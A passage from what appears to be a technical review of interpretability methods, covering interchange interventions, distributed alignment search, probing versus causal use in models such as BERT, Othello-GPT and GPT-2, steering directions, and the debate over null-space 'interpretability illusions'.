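A swap that moves the output towards "Paris" shows that the activation carries something about the landmark. An exact hypothesis about what an activation carries makes a stronger prediction, because it specifies the output of every swap. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain this with a network that adds three digits, *x*, *y* and *z*. The hypothesis is that the network follows the algorithm

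*S* = *x* + *y*, output = *S* + *z*

and that a certain location in the network holds *S*. Take (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 5, 6) as the source. Making the swap in the algorithm replaces *S* = 3 with *S* = 9, so the output should be 9 + 3 = 12. The researcher then copies the location's activation from the source run into the base run and checks whether the network also outputs 12.

Other hypotheses about the same location predict other outputs:

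| What the location holds | Prediction with source (4, 5, 6) | Prediction with source (4, 6, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| *x* + *y* | 12 | 13 |
| *x* | 9 | 9 |
| *y* | 9 | 10 |
| *z* | 9 | 12 |
| The complete sum | 15 | 19 |
| Nothing that the output depends on | 6 | 6 |

Only the second source can distinguish between *x*, *y* and *z*. Deleting the location's activation would be less informative than either swap, because it would spoil the answer under each of the first five hypotheses and so could only rule out the last. After a swap, the network has to output one particular number out of the 28 possible sums to match the prediction, and a network that the intervention has just damaged is unlikely to do that repeatedly. This advantage shrinks when there are few possible answers. With only two, a damaged network would match the prediction about half the time.

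If the network's output matches the algorithm's for every pair of inputs and every variable, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. Each variable in the algorithm corresponds to its own part of the network, and changing that part has the same effect on the output as changing the variable. The algorithm leaves out everything else about the network, much as a program leaves out the voltages in a computer.

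A match is weak evidence when the algorithm predicts no change in the output, because a location that has no effect on the output will also pass the test. Geiger and colleagues therefore concentrated on pairs where the algorithm predicted a different output after the swap. They tested BERT on a task about how sentences containing words such as "every" and "no" relate to each other, using 1,000 examples, which give a million ordered pairs. They looked for the largest set of examples in which all swaps gave the predicted result. For almost every step of a tree-shaped algorithm, they found a location in BERT that passed the test for a substantial set. The sets were much smaller for a recurrent network, which was also less accurate on the task (46 per cent, against 88 for BERT).

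### Swapping part of an activation

One location may carry several variables, and copying the complete activation changes them all. To change only one, a researcher can patch a subspace. Let *h*_b and *h*_s be the activations in the base and source runs. Let *P* be a matrix whose columns are directions of length one, all at right angles to one another. The patch replaces *h*_b with

*h*_b + *PP*ᵀ(*h*_s − *h*_b)

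The product *P*ᵀ(*h*_s − *h*_b) gives the difference between the two activations along each chosen direction, and multiplying by *P* converts those differences into changes in the units. The resulting activation matches the source within the subspace and the base in directions orthogonal to it. If *P* has as many columns as the layer has units, the formula gives *h*_s, so the operation is equivalent to whole-state patching.

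Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give a small example in which neither unit holds a variable by itself. The inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂ are each 0 or 1, and the network has to decide whether both are 1:

*h*₁ = 0.94*x*₁ − 0.34*x*₂, *h*₂ = 0.34*x*₁ + 0.94*x*₂, output = "true" if *h*₁ + *h*₂ > 1.8

The base (0, 1) has activation (−0.34, 0.94), and the source (1, 0) has activation (0.94, 0.34). The output is "false" for both, so copying the whole activation gives "false". But if we swap only *x*₁, the algorithm combines *x*₁ = 1 from the source with *x*₂ = 1 from the base and predicts "true". The direction (0.94, 0.34) carries *x*₁, and the two activations differ by 1 along it. Patching it gives (−0.34, 0.94) + (0.94, 0.34) = (0.60, 1.28). These components sum to 1.88, so the network outputs "true".

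Copying the first unit would also have worked for this pair, but with (1, 1) as the source it gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54 and the wrong output. Copying along the direction still gives the right output.

### Training the subspace

In a real network nobody knows the direction in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method that Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced in the same paper, finds it by training. The researcher writes down an algorithm, chooses one of its variables and generates many pairs of inputs. For each pair, the algorithm supplies the output that should follow the swap. Gradient descent then adjusts *P* to minimise

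Σ loss(network's output after patching along *P*, algorithm's output after the same swap)

where the sum runs over the pairs. The network's weights stay frozen. DAS can fit several variables at once, each with its own subspace, and leaves the rest of the activation at its base value. In the original method the researcher chooses the number of dimensions by hand, but *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version that learns it.

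The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

IIA = number of swaps where network and algorithm give the same output / number of swaps tested

If the base and source are always the same input, IIA is ordinary accuracy (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023, *Causal Abstraction*). Near-identical pairs can therefore produce a high score without testing much.

The first network in the DAS paper received four objects and had to decide whether the first pair and the last pair were either both equal or both unequal. The natural algorithm computes a "left" relation for the first pair and a "right" relation for the last, then compares them. For the base input (A, A, B, C), the left relation is "equal", the right is "unequal" and the answer is "false". Replacing the left relation with that of a source input that begins with two different objects should change the answer to "true".

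In a layer of 16 units, DAS reached an IIA of 0.97 with two dimensions for each relation. A search through groups of individual units reached only 0.60. The same DAS setting scored 0.54 in the next layer and 0.50 (chance) in the last, probably because those layers had already begun to combine the relations into an answer. An alternative algorithm, in which the network stores only the identity of the first object, scored about 0.5 everywhere.

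Results in language models have been more mixed. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for such methods, tested whether models carry the one when they add. Since 17 + 25 involves a carry and 30 + 47 does not, replacing the carry in the first sum with its value from the second should change the answer from 42 to 32. At the best layer, DAS produced the expected change in 65 per cent of swaps in Llama 3.1 8B and 35 per cent in Gemma 2 2B. It reached 99 per cent in Llama when the swapped variable was the answer to a multiple-choice question. A low score may mean that the model uses another algorithm or that the search failed. A failed search at least partly explains the score in Gemma, since a method that only selected existing units reached 43 per cent.

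### Controls

DAS trains on the same outcome it reports, so a high score needs to be compared with baselines. Patching random subspaces of the same size shows how much any patch would achieve. But a random direction in a layer of 1,000 units captures on average only a thousandth of the squared difference between two activations, so patching it will nearly always seem to have little effect. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) deals with this by enlarging the random patch until it changes the activation as much as the learned one does.

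DAS training can also exploit accidental structure. When Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to untrained networks that performed at chance on the equality task, it could raise IIA in networks with hidden layers far larger than the input, but not in small networks. *CausalGym* (2024), a benchmark of grammatical tasks, adapts control tasks from probing to interventions so that it can compare DAS with other methods more fairly.

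The method should be scored on new pairs. The scores for the equality network above come from training pairs, so they are weaker evidence than they look. Mueller and colleagues keep a private test set, which for one task contains names and objects absent from the public training and test data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also recommends testing on new families of prompts and patching unrelated activations as a control.

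Patching the whole state at the same location is a baseline that needs no training. A subspace can legitimately have a higher IIA than the whole state when the location holds several variables, as in the two-unit example. But when the aim is only to reproduce the source's answer, a learned subspace that moves the output further than the whole state does is suspicious, because the training objective can inflate the effect.

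Finally, a swap should leave some things unchanged. In the addition example, the correct result of 32 keeps the final 2 of the original answer. Multiple-choice questions allow a similar check. Suppose the base labels its options A to D and the fourth is correct, while the source labels them K to N and the second is correct. Swapping only the position of the answer should give B, the base's label for the second option. Swapping the answer itself should give L, so a patch that always gives L has moved more than the position.

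### What a successful swap leaves open

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that even an IIA of 100 per cent makes the algorithm a faithful explanation only for the interventions that the researcher performed. Other prompts may use other parts of the network, and the network may hold a second copy of the same variable elsewhere.

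The subspace may also hold something more basic than the variable in the hypothesis. In the second DAS experiment, Geiger and colleagues studied a BERT model that decides whether one sentence implies another when the two differ in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". They hypothesized that BERT computes whether the first word implies the second. Every swap of this relation in a 256-dimensional subspace of layer 9 produced the predicted output. They then trained a further division inside that subspace and could swap the identity of a single word with an IIA of 0.98. The subspace held a record of both words rather than the relation itself, which later layers could work out from that record. The same check on the equality network gave an IIA of 0.51, so the relation was the better description of what that network's subspace held.

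A deeper problem is how much freedom to allow in matching the network to the algorithm. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) compares two circuits that solve the equality task for four binary inputs. The first computes the left and right relations and compares them. In the second, *D*₁ holds the left relation, *D*₂ holds the final answer, and the output copies *D*₂. Nothing depends on *D*₁, so by itself it has no effect on the output.

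Now define a new variable *E*, which is 1 if *D*₁ and *D*₂ are equal and 0 otherwise. *E* always matches the right relation. If we describe the second circuit in terms of *D*₁ and *E*, it implements the first circuit's algorithm perfectly. Swapping *D*₁ while holding *E* fixed forces *D*₂ to change too, which changes the output, so this description gives *D*₁ a causal role that it doesn't have in the circuit.

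DAS could not make this match because *E* is not a weighted sum of *D*₁ and *D*₂, but more flexible methods could. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that nonlinear methods substantially improved scores on the MIB benchmark. Some of that gain may come from variables that models store in a nonlinear form and some from the methods' extra freedom to construct a variable that fits, and a higher IIA alone is not enough to separate the two.

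## Decodability and causal effect measured in the same model

Amnesic probing compared decodability with causal effect for six properties in BERT. Researchers have since made finer comparisons, running probes and interventions on the same token position, the same direction or separate parts of one direction. The two measurements agree in some cases but not others.

### A transformer that counts objects

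A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and computes an activation for each patch at every layer. An extra position, the CLS token, gathers information from the patches, and the network computes its answer from this token's final activation. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* examines a 12-layer vision transformer that counts up to ten squares and rectangles without error.

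The researchers trained linear probes to recover the count from a randomly chosen object's activation and from the CLS token. For the interventions, they used pairs of images, such as one with objects A and B and one with A alone. They copied A's activation from the two-object run into the one-object run. A looks the same in both images, so this can change the answer only if A's activation already contains information about the rest of the image.

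| Activation | Accuracy of a probe for the count | Does patching change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Object A, middle layers | Low but rising | Yes |
| Object A, final layers | Above 90% | No |
| CLS token, middle layers | About 90% | No |
| CLS token, final layers | High | Yes |

Patching the CLS token at the end was certain to have an effect, and patching an object after the last attention layer was certain to have none, because no information moves between positions by then. In the middle layers, the CLS token already holds the count, but patching it there has no effect. The researchers suggest that this is because later layers are still adding information from the objects, though they call their account preliminary.

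### Used but poorly decodable

The middle-layer objects are harder to explain. The probes recovered the count poorly from their activations, yet copying A's activation from the two-object run changed the answer from 1 to 2, and the reverse copy changed it from 2 to 1. Tests with more objects suggest a reason. When the researchers copied a rectangle's activation from an image of three or four objects into an image of the rectangle alone, the answer rose to 2 but never higher. The activation seems to carry something less specific than a number, perhaps that the image contains other objects. A probe for the exact count would do badly on such a signal even if a probe for "more than one object" did well.

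An activation can also affect an answer without containing it. In the early layers, copying the activation of object B into the one-object run changed the answer from 1 to 2, although that activation only needs to encode that an object is present at that location. The poor decodability may also be partly due to weak probes, since they were trained on only 750 images and each activation has 768 numbers.

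### Decodable and used: the Othello board

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square grid. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random games written as lists of moves. They never gave the model the board or the rules, but its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time.

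They then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20 per cent of the time. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong as little as 1.7 per cent of the time, compared with about 26 per cent on an untrained copy of the model.

To test whether the model uses the board, Li and colleagues changed one square at a time. They adjusted the activation at the latest move by gradient descent until the probe's output matched the altered board, and repeated the adjustment at each later layer, because those layers also draw on unedited activations. If the model uses the board, and the altered board has *N* legal moves, the model's top *N* predictions should be those moves. Without an edit, the predictions contained 2.72 errors on average, counting both illegal moves and missed legal ones. The edit reduced this to 0.12. It also worked for boards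 that no legal game can reach. This is strong evidence that the model uses the board, because each edit was checked against a specific set of moves.

The linear probes had failed because they were trained to predict each disc's colour. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes to predict whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. Probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" reached 99.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 75 per cent for the colours. A disc's colour depends on both its owner and whose turn it is, and a weighted sum of the two cannot compute it. Adding the new probe's direction to the activations at every layer to flip a disc reduced the errors to 0.10. When they erased a disc instead, the errors fell from 2.73 to 0.02.

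Even the 75 per cent accuracy for colours depended little on the model's record of the board. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares probes with a baseline that has only the list of moves and ignores flipped discs. Adding the model's activations to this baseline did not improve accuracy for colours, but improved it by 18 percentage points for "mine" and "theirs".

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) looks for a second copy of the board. It reports that removing the probe's two directions for each square after layer 5 lowered a retrained probe's accuracy from 99.4 to 33 per cent. The paper concludes that the representation is unique, but the test covers only linear copies at that layer. The 33 per cent figure is odd because, by Li and colleagues' count, a probe that always answered "empty" would be right about half the time.

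The board representation explains only part of the model's behaviour. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board, so the model probably has a shortcut for late positions. Editing the board representation still worked in a test on 1,000 endgames, with an average of only 0.112 errors. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports more limited success, with interventions working mostly in the middle layers and early in the game. The difference may be partly due to the strength of the edit, since Nanda and colleagues intervened at every layer.

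### Decodable and unused

After the brackets "( [", the next closing bracket must be "]". A network can predict this by finding the most recent open bracket, without computing how deeply the brackets are nested. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports that a probe's estimates of depth correlated with the true depth at 0.67, but removing the probe's subspace did not reduce accuracy on the harder sequences. Blocking attention to the most recent open bracket caused accuracy to collapse.

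*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that decodability matched causal effect in one model trained on text and images but not in another. The researchers looked for a direction separating text activations from image activations and removed it while the models solved text-only puzzles. In Chameleon-7B, the direction was most decodable at the layer where removing it did the most damage. Removing it there lowered accuracy on navigation puzzles by 27.6 percentage points and raised accuracy on logical expressions by 5.6. BAGEL has separate paths for understanding and generating images. A probe using one direction from its understanding path was 73 per cent accurate, but removing that direction did not reduce accuracy on spatial puzzles more than on logical ones.

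Between these extremes, some information has a small effect. *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (2026) studies models that judge a speaker's emotion. Swapping the decodable emotion information outside the model's answer readout changed answers by at most about 2 percentage points at the main layer tested, while swapping the part aligned with the readout changed them by up to about 50 points. *Represented but Ignored* (2026) describes audio models whose answers reflect only part of the decodable information about tone of voice. Adding a direction for that information, or patching in activations from other recordings, still shifted the answers.

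Information can also affect one behaviour but not another. When a language model reasons in writing, a probe can often decode an answer before the model states it, which may suggest that the model has already settled on its final answer. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) tests this by swapping in activations associated with a different candidate answer. The swap changed the next answer the model mentioned in 70.0 per cent of cases, compared with 8.6 per cent when the activation came from a random position in the same text. The final answer changed in only 0.5 per cent of cases, compared with 0.3 per cent with no intervention. The probe had decoded the answer the model was about to mention, which was not yet its final answer.

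### Splitting a truth probe into features

A single probe direction can combine parts that affect the model's output with parts that do not. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a direction in Gemma-2-9B that separates true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. They told the model to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. Removing the whole direction from layer 20 changed 18.1 per cent of the answers, so the direction as a whole had a causal effect. They then tested which parts of it produce that effect.

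They divided the activation using a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite each activation *h* as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, here of 16,384. Each dictionary direction *d*ᵢ is a feature, and *f*ᵢ is its strength on a given input. If *w* holds the probe's weights, then

*w*ᵀ*h* ≈ Σᵢ *f*ᵢ(*w*ᵀ*d*ᵢ)

Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features by their alignment with the probe, |*w*ᵀ*d*ᵢ|, and separately by how much a small change in *f*ᵢ would affect the model's preference for "True" over "False". Twelve features were in the top 100 of both lists.

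Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed 13 per cent of answers, and removing 54 changed 27 per cent. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6 per cent, and removing random features changed 1 per cent. The difference between shared and probe-only features was smaller when the researchers ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. In that test, removing the shared features changed 12.2 per cent of answers, and removing the probe-only features changed 8.5 per cent.

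A comparison of several sets of 16 features complicates the paper's title:

| Features removed | Answers changed (%) | Relative shift in the probe's output |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's output | 17.6 | 0.40 |
| High on both lists | 12.1 | 0.05 |
| Best aligned with the probe | 6.1 | 0.16 |
| Largest effect on the model's preference, by gradient | 5.4 | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8 | 0.00 |

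The researchers chose the features in the top row using only the probe and how active each feature was, without looking at the model's answers. Removing these 16 features had nearly as much effect as removing the whole direction. Judging importance from the probe's weights alone did not work, and Haufe and colleagues convert weights into activation patterns because of the same problem.

It is also unclear whether the shared features encode whether a statement is true. Removing 16 of these features changed the model's answers to 90 of 800 test statements, 86 of them from "True" to "False". Tiwari and colleagues explain this as the loss of evidence for "True", but removing features that favour the word "True" regardless of the statement would produce the same pattern. The features affect the answer, but the definition of causal use also requires the answer to change in the way the encoded information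 predicts.

### Directions for probing and directions for steering

Even when a model uses information, the direction that best detects it may not be the best one to push along. Sadeghi and Becker tested this with the family of directions described earlier, which runs from the best probe to the difference between the class averages. They used three language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters and two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment. Stronger pushes have larger effects of every kind, so they compared directions at strengths that changed the models' predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount.

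The best probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference in averages. But when used to steer towards truthful answers, the best probe had only 21 to 64 per cent of the effect of the difference in averages. Across ten layers, three models and two concepts, the directions that worked best for steering were closer to the difference in averages than those that worked best for probing in 59 of 60 combinations.

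The difference in averages does not always steer best. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well, and a direction between the two steered 27 to 56 per cent better than the difference in averages. That gain shrank or disappeared when the researchers used the same kind of text for probing and steering.

The two-channel example, where the best probe's weights are (1, −1), shows why the direction of a good probe can be poor for steering. A push of length 1 along that direction moves the signal channel by only 0.71 and the noise channel just as far. Sadeghi and Becker assumed that only the part of a push along the difference in averages affects behaviour. This assumption correctly predicted where steering would work best in all six of their main tests.

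They also transferred directions from one model to another using linear maps fitted on neutral text. The transferred probes kept 81 to 91 per cent of their above-chance performance. The transferred steering directions had 44 to 93 per cent of the effect of the target model's own directions, and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 comparisons. Directions transferred between models can therefore be better at detecting a concept than at using it to change behaviour.

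In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) measured the angle between detection and steering directions in Gemma 2-2B. When asked for data in JSON, the model normally wraps its output in code-formatting marks. One direction both detected this behavior and removed it completely when added to the activations. The angle between detection and steering is zero in this case only because the researchers used the same vector for both. A separate direction they built from the activations was nearly perpendicular to that vector.

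The other behaviour was inventing facts, as in answering a question about the capital of the non-existent country Norlandia. From layer 5 onwards, a probe separated invented names from real ones perfectly. The angle between a detection direction and a direction that produces refusals was about 83 degrees (a cosine of 0.12). This angle is unremarkable, because most pairs of directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions are close to right angles. Even two directions that each detected invented names almost perfectly were about 83 degrees apart.

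Galeone and colleagues tested whether the angle predicts how well a behaviour can be steered and concluded that it does not. Llama 3.2-1B had a similar angle but refused every question about an invented name. In a parallel from board games, *MetaOthello* (2026) reports that probes trained on one set of rules could edit boards under another almost as well as the correct probes, even when the two sets of probes had only moderately similar weights.

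The steering results are more informative than the angles. Adding one detection direction to Gemma reduced invented answers from about 70 to 40 per cent, while adding the other increased them. When the more successful direction was rotated 15 degrees towards refusal, adding it raised refusals from 40 per cent without intervention to 73 per cent for obviously invented names, and from 13 to 60 per cent for subtler ones. This test did not compare the rotated direction with the original. In a smaller test with 20 invented names, Gemma refused 17 with the original direction and 18 with the rotated one, so the rotation itself may have contributed little.

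### Wrong answers with the right one still decodable

In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) gave models prompts that assign a word to each of two keys, for example "apple" to KEY1 and "banana" to KEY2. After some filler text, the prompt asks for the word assigned to KEY1. With 256 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B gave the right word in 20.0 per cent of trials. When it chose a wrong word from the roughly 50 candidates, a linear probe on the final layer recovered the right one with 73.9 per cent accuracy.

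Guessing among all the candidates would be right about 2 per cent of the time, but this baseline makes the probe look better than it should, because guessing among only the words in the prompt would be right more often. Accuracy fell to 0.390 when the filler was 512 tokens long. In a harder task, where the prompt assigns several words to one key and asks for the first, accuracy was 0.354 and 0.124 at the same two filler lengths.

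Karim and colleagues also patched activations from successful runs into failed ones. Patching late attention layers tended to restore the right word, whereas the late layers that process each position separately tended to corrupt it. Repeating the correct assignment every 128 tokens raised the number of correct answers at a filler length of 1,024 tokens from 0 to 399 out of 400. This remedy is useful, but it gives the model the information again, closer to the question, so it does not show that the activations in the failed runs still held the information.

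Karim and colleagues describe the answer in such cases as present but not used. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, give a counterexample to the inference that the information was lost on the way to the output. Let the right answer *Z* be 0 or 1 with equal probability, let the final activation *R* equal *Z*, and let the scores for the two answers be

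score of answer 0 = 0, score of answer 1 = *Z* − 2

The second score is −2 or −1, so the network always answers 0. When that answer is wrong, a probe on *R* recovers the right one. But the second score also determines *Z* exactly, so no information has been lost. The activation also affects the output, because the probability of answer 1 is 27 per cent when 1 is correct and 12 per cent when it is not. The effect is too small to change the network's answer.

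A fairer test compares a probe on the final activation with a probe on the scores. Ravulapalli and Chadha did this for Pythia-1.4B, using prompts that contained six possible answers. On 193 errors from the fully trained model, they detected no advantage for the activation probe. However, the two probes were right only 14.0 and 18.1 per cent of the time, close to the 16.7 per cent expected from guessing among the six answers, so they could easily miss a real loss of information.

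They also tried to repair errors by steering at different stages of training. They pushed the activation towards the correct answer, towards the answer the probe decoded, or by the same distance in a random direction.

| Training step | Errors | Repaired, correct answer as target | Repaired, probe's answer as target | Repaired, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 324 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| 8,000 | 298 | 239 | 56 | 12 |
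| 143,000 | 271 | 241 | 174 | 21 |

At step 8,000, steering towards the correct answer repaired 80 per cent of errors, but steering towards the probe's answer repaired only 19 per cent. The researchers supplied the correct answer, so the repairs made with it do not show that the model's activations contained it. The 174 repairs at the end of training are better evidence that they did, because the target came from the activations, but they do not show that the model relies on the same direction when nobody intervenes.

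### What a failed steering attempt shows

A failed intervention shows that one edit, at one place and strength, did not change the behaviour on the inputs tested. Concluding that the model does not use the information is riskier, because several researchers have found an effective intervention after another one failed.

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) studied conflicts between a developer's instructions and a user's, such as when one asks for JSON and the other for plain prose. Llama-3.1-8B usually followed the user. A probe predicted which side would win with 97 per cent accuracy, while predictions from the type of prompt alone were 80 per cent accurate. On four kinds of conflict, adding the direction that best separated the outcomes raised compliance with the developer from 13.2 to only 15.6 per cent. Adding the average of four probe directions,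 one for each kind of conflict, raised it to 53.0 per cent.

The researchers may also have estimated the direction badly. In Chameleon-30B, a larger relative of Chameleon-7B, Zhang and colleagues first computed their text–image direction without running real images through the model. Removing it had no selective effect in any of 19 combinations of layers and strengths. When they computed it from real images, the direction was substantially different, and removing it from the middle layers harmed performance on navigation puzzles far more than on logical expressions.

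Steering works better on some inputs than on others. Sadeghi and Becker steered their models towards answering that they did not know. This raised the share of wrong answers replaced by such responses by 18 to 44 percentage points when the models had given the wrong answer inconsistently, but by only 2 to 5 points when they had repeated it almost every time. Someone who tested only the repeated answers might have dismissed a direction that worked well on the inconsistent ones.

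A stronger intervention does not always help, because it can make the output incoherent. At one setting, Balp-Straffon and colleagues measured an apparent compliance rate of 27.6 per cent, but 98.3 per cent of the replies were repetitive loops. They therefore counted compliance only among coherent replies.

An edit that has little effect is more informative if a comparable edit at the same layer has a large one. In the study of emotion in speech, for example, swapping the part aligned with the readout had a large effect, so it is less likely that swapping the other part had little effect merely because the model was insensitive to changes at that layer. The model might still use the same information along another direction, in a nonlinear form or at another layer.

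Replacing the whole activation at one location with the activation from another input replaces the information in every direction there, including anything encoded nonlinearly. If this never changes the network's answer, even when the two inputs have different answers, then changing the information at that location is not enough to change the answer. The network may still have a backup copy of that information elsewhere.

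## How interventions can mislead

A successful intervention can mislead as much as a failed one. Patching a direction may change the output exactly as a hypothesis predicts, even if the network does not normally use that direction to pass on the information.

### An effect from two parts that have none

Suppose a layer has two units. Unit 1 has a value of 2 for pictures of cats and 0 for pictures of dogs, and unit 2 has a value of 0 for both. The output weights are (0, 1), so the output equals the value of unit 2 and does not depend on unit 1, the only unit that varies with the animal.

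A researcher now patches the component along the direction (1, 1)/√2 from a cat run, with activation (2, 0), into a dog run, with activation (0, 0). The two activations differ by 2/√2 = √2 along this direction, so the patch adds √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (1, 1) to the dog run's activation, and the output rises from 0 to 1.

| Copied from the cat run | Patched activation | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| Complete activation | (2, 0) | 0 |
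| Unit 1 | (2, 0) | 0 |
| Unit 2 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Direction (1, 1)/√2 | (1, 1) | 1 |
| Direction (1, −1)/√2 | (1, −1) | −1 |

The direction (1, 1)/√2 overlaps both units. The patch takes the difference between cat and dog in unit 1 and writes half of it into unit 2, where it affects the output. Without the intervention, that information does not move from unit 1 to unit 2.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion. They call unit 1 causally disconnected because setting it to any value leaves the output unchanged, and unit 2 dormant because swapping its natural values has almost no effect, though setting it to some other value would change the output. They prove that mixing the two units in equal parts gives the largest effect.

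### The direction in GPT-2

Transformers have many disconnected directions. Each layer contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each token position separately. In GPT-2-small, the MLP expands 768 numbers to 3,072 hidden units and then maps them back to 768, so the null space of the last step has at least 2,304 dimensions.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in unfinished sentences that name two people, such as Mary and John, and then repeat one of the names, as in "John gave a bottle of milk to". GPT-2 completes this sentence with "Mary". According to earlier work by Wang and colleagues, attention heads in layers 7 and 8 encode whether the repeated name came first or second, and later heads use this information to select the other name. The MLP in layer 8 is between these two groups of heads but contributes little.

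The researchers used DAS to train one direction in the hidden units of that MLP and another in the residual stream, the running total of every component's output. The table shows how far each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. On average, a reduction of 100 per cent removes the preference, and a larger one reverses it.

| Location | Learned direction (%) | Same direction without its null-space part (%) | Complete activation (%) |
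|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden units of the layer 8 MLP | 46.7 | 13.5 | −8 |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7 | 127.5 | 123.6 |

The MLP direction lost most of its effect without its null-space part, and copying the complete MLP activation slightly strengthened the preference for the right name. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect. For the residual-stream row, the researchers removed the part that the three main name-choosing heads cannot read, because no direction in the residual stream is in the null space of every later component.

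Overfitting is an unlikely explanation, because the test sentences had different names, objects, places and templates from the training sentences. The researchers also replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices and found a direction with an even stronger effect. So such a direction can exist even if the MLP has learned nothing about names.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern for facts in the larger GPT-2-XL. Intervening along a learned MLP direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect disappeared when they removed the direction's null-space part. Hase and colleagues had found that ROME, a method that overwrites a fact by making a small change to an MLP's weights, works even in layers that do not seem to store the fact. The null-space effect may explain why. Makelov and colleagues show that in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2-XL, a ROME edit is nearly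 equivalent to an intervention along one direction, and that this intervention also relies on the direction's null-space part.

Two controls detect the problem in these cases: repeating the patch without the null-space part, and patching the component's complete activation. Makelov and colleagues also recommend searching the residual stream instead of individual MLPs, because everything earlier layers computed at a token position passes through it.

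### Whether this is an illusion

Wu and colleagues, including several developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion" and consider the evidence weak. Patching the MLP direction changed GPT-2's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. They add that a percentage reduction in preference can exaggerate a trivial change. For example, if the probability a model gives the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, its preference for that name falls by about half.

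GPT-2's preferences are much stronger than that, however. On average it favours the right name by odds of about 33 to 1, and cutting the log odds by 46.7 per cent still leaves odds of roughly 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues point out that three components, each with this effect, would together reliably change the answer.

The objection to the factual experiment is more damaging. Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. Many directions could pass that test, since a patch only has to produce one particular answer.

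Wu and colleagues also argue that the null-space test rejects good directions. They use a toy network from the original paper, which turns an input *x* into hidden activations (*x*, 0, *x*) and reads them with weights (0, 2, 1), so that it outputs *x*. Makelov and colleagues regard the third unit as the genuine route and the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 as illusory. Patching either from an input of 5 into an input of 1 gives an output of 5:

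- the third unit gives (1, 0, 5), and 2 × 0 + 5 = 5
- the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives (3, 2, 1), and 2 × 2 + 1 = 5

Removing the null-space part of the third unit's direction leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Wu and colleagues calculate that patching with this remainder gives an output of only 1.8, which would mean that the genuine route fails the test. But they use the remainder at its reduced length, while the test requires patching the subspace it spans, which means rescaling it to a length of one. Rescaling restores the output to 5, although Wu and colleagues expect it to lower the output further.

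The supposedly illusory direction passes the test for the same reason. With only one output number, both directions leave the same remainder, so the test cannot distinguish them. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial in this network, because rotating the hidden layer makes the two directions swap roles. The two-unit example is clearer because copying the full activation there has no effect.

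The two groups agree on what the patch does to the activations but disagree about how to describe a component whose parts have effects that cancel. In the last two rows of the cat-and-dog table, the layer could be described as contributing nothing or as containing two signals about the animal with opposite effects. Wu and colleagues would treat well-supported cases as "evidence of latent causal structure". Makelov and colleagues think that such exact cancellation is unlikely to be common, and that under the second description their argument would imply it in nearly every MLP between two communicating components.

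Makelov and colleagues have the better case that GPT-2 does not normally use the MLP direction. The direction's effect depends on a part of it that the next step cannot read, and a similar direction exists even when the weights are random. The definition of causal use also requires changing only the information in question, but the cat-and-dog patch changes a unit that carries no information about the animal. Wu and colleagues are right that the effect is real. It shows how the network would respond to an activation it does not normally produce, which is useful for controlling the model.

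### States the network never produces

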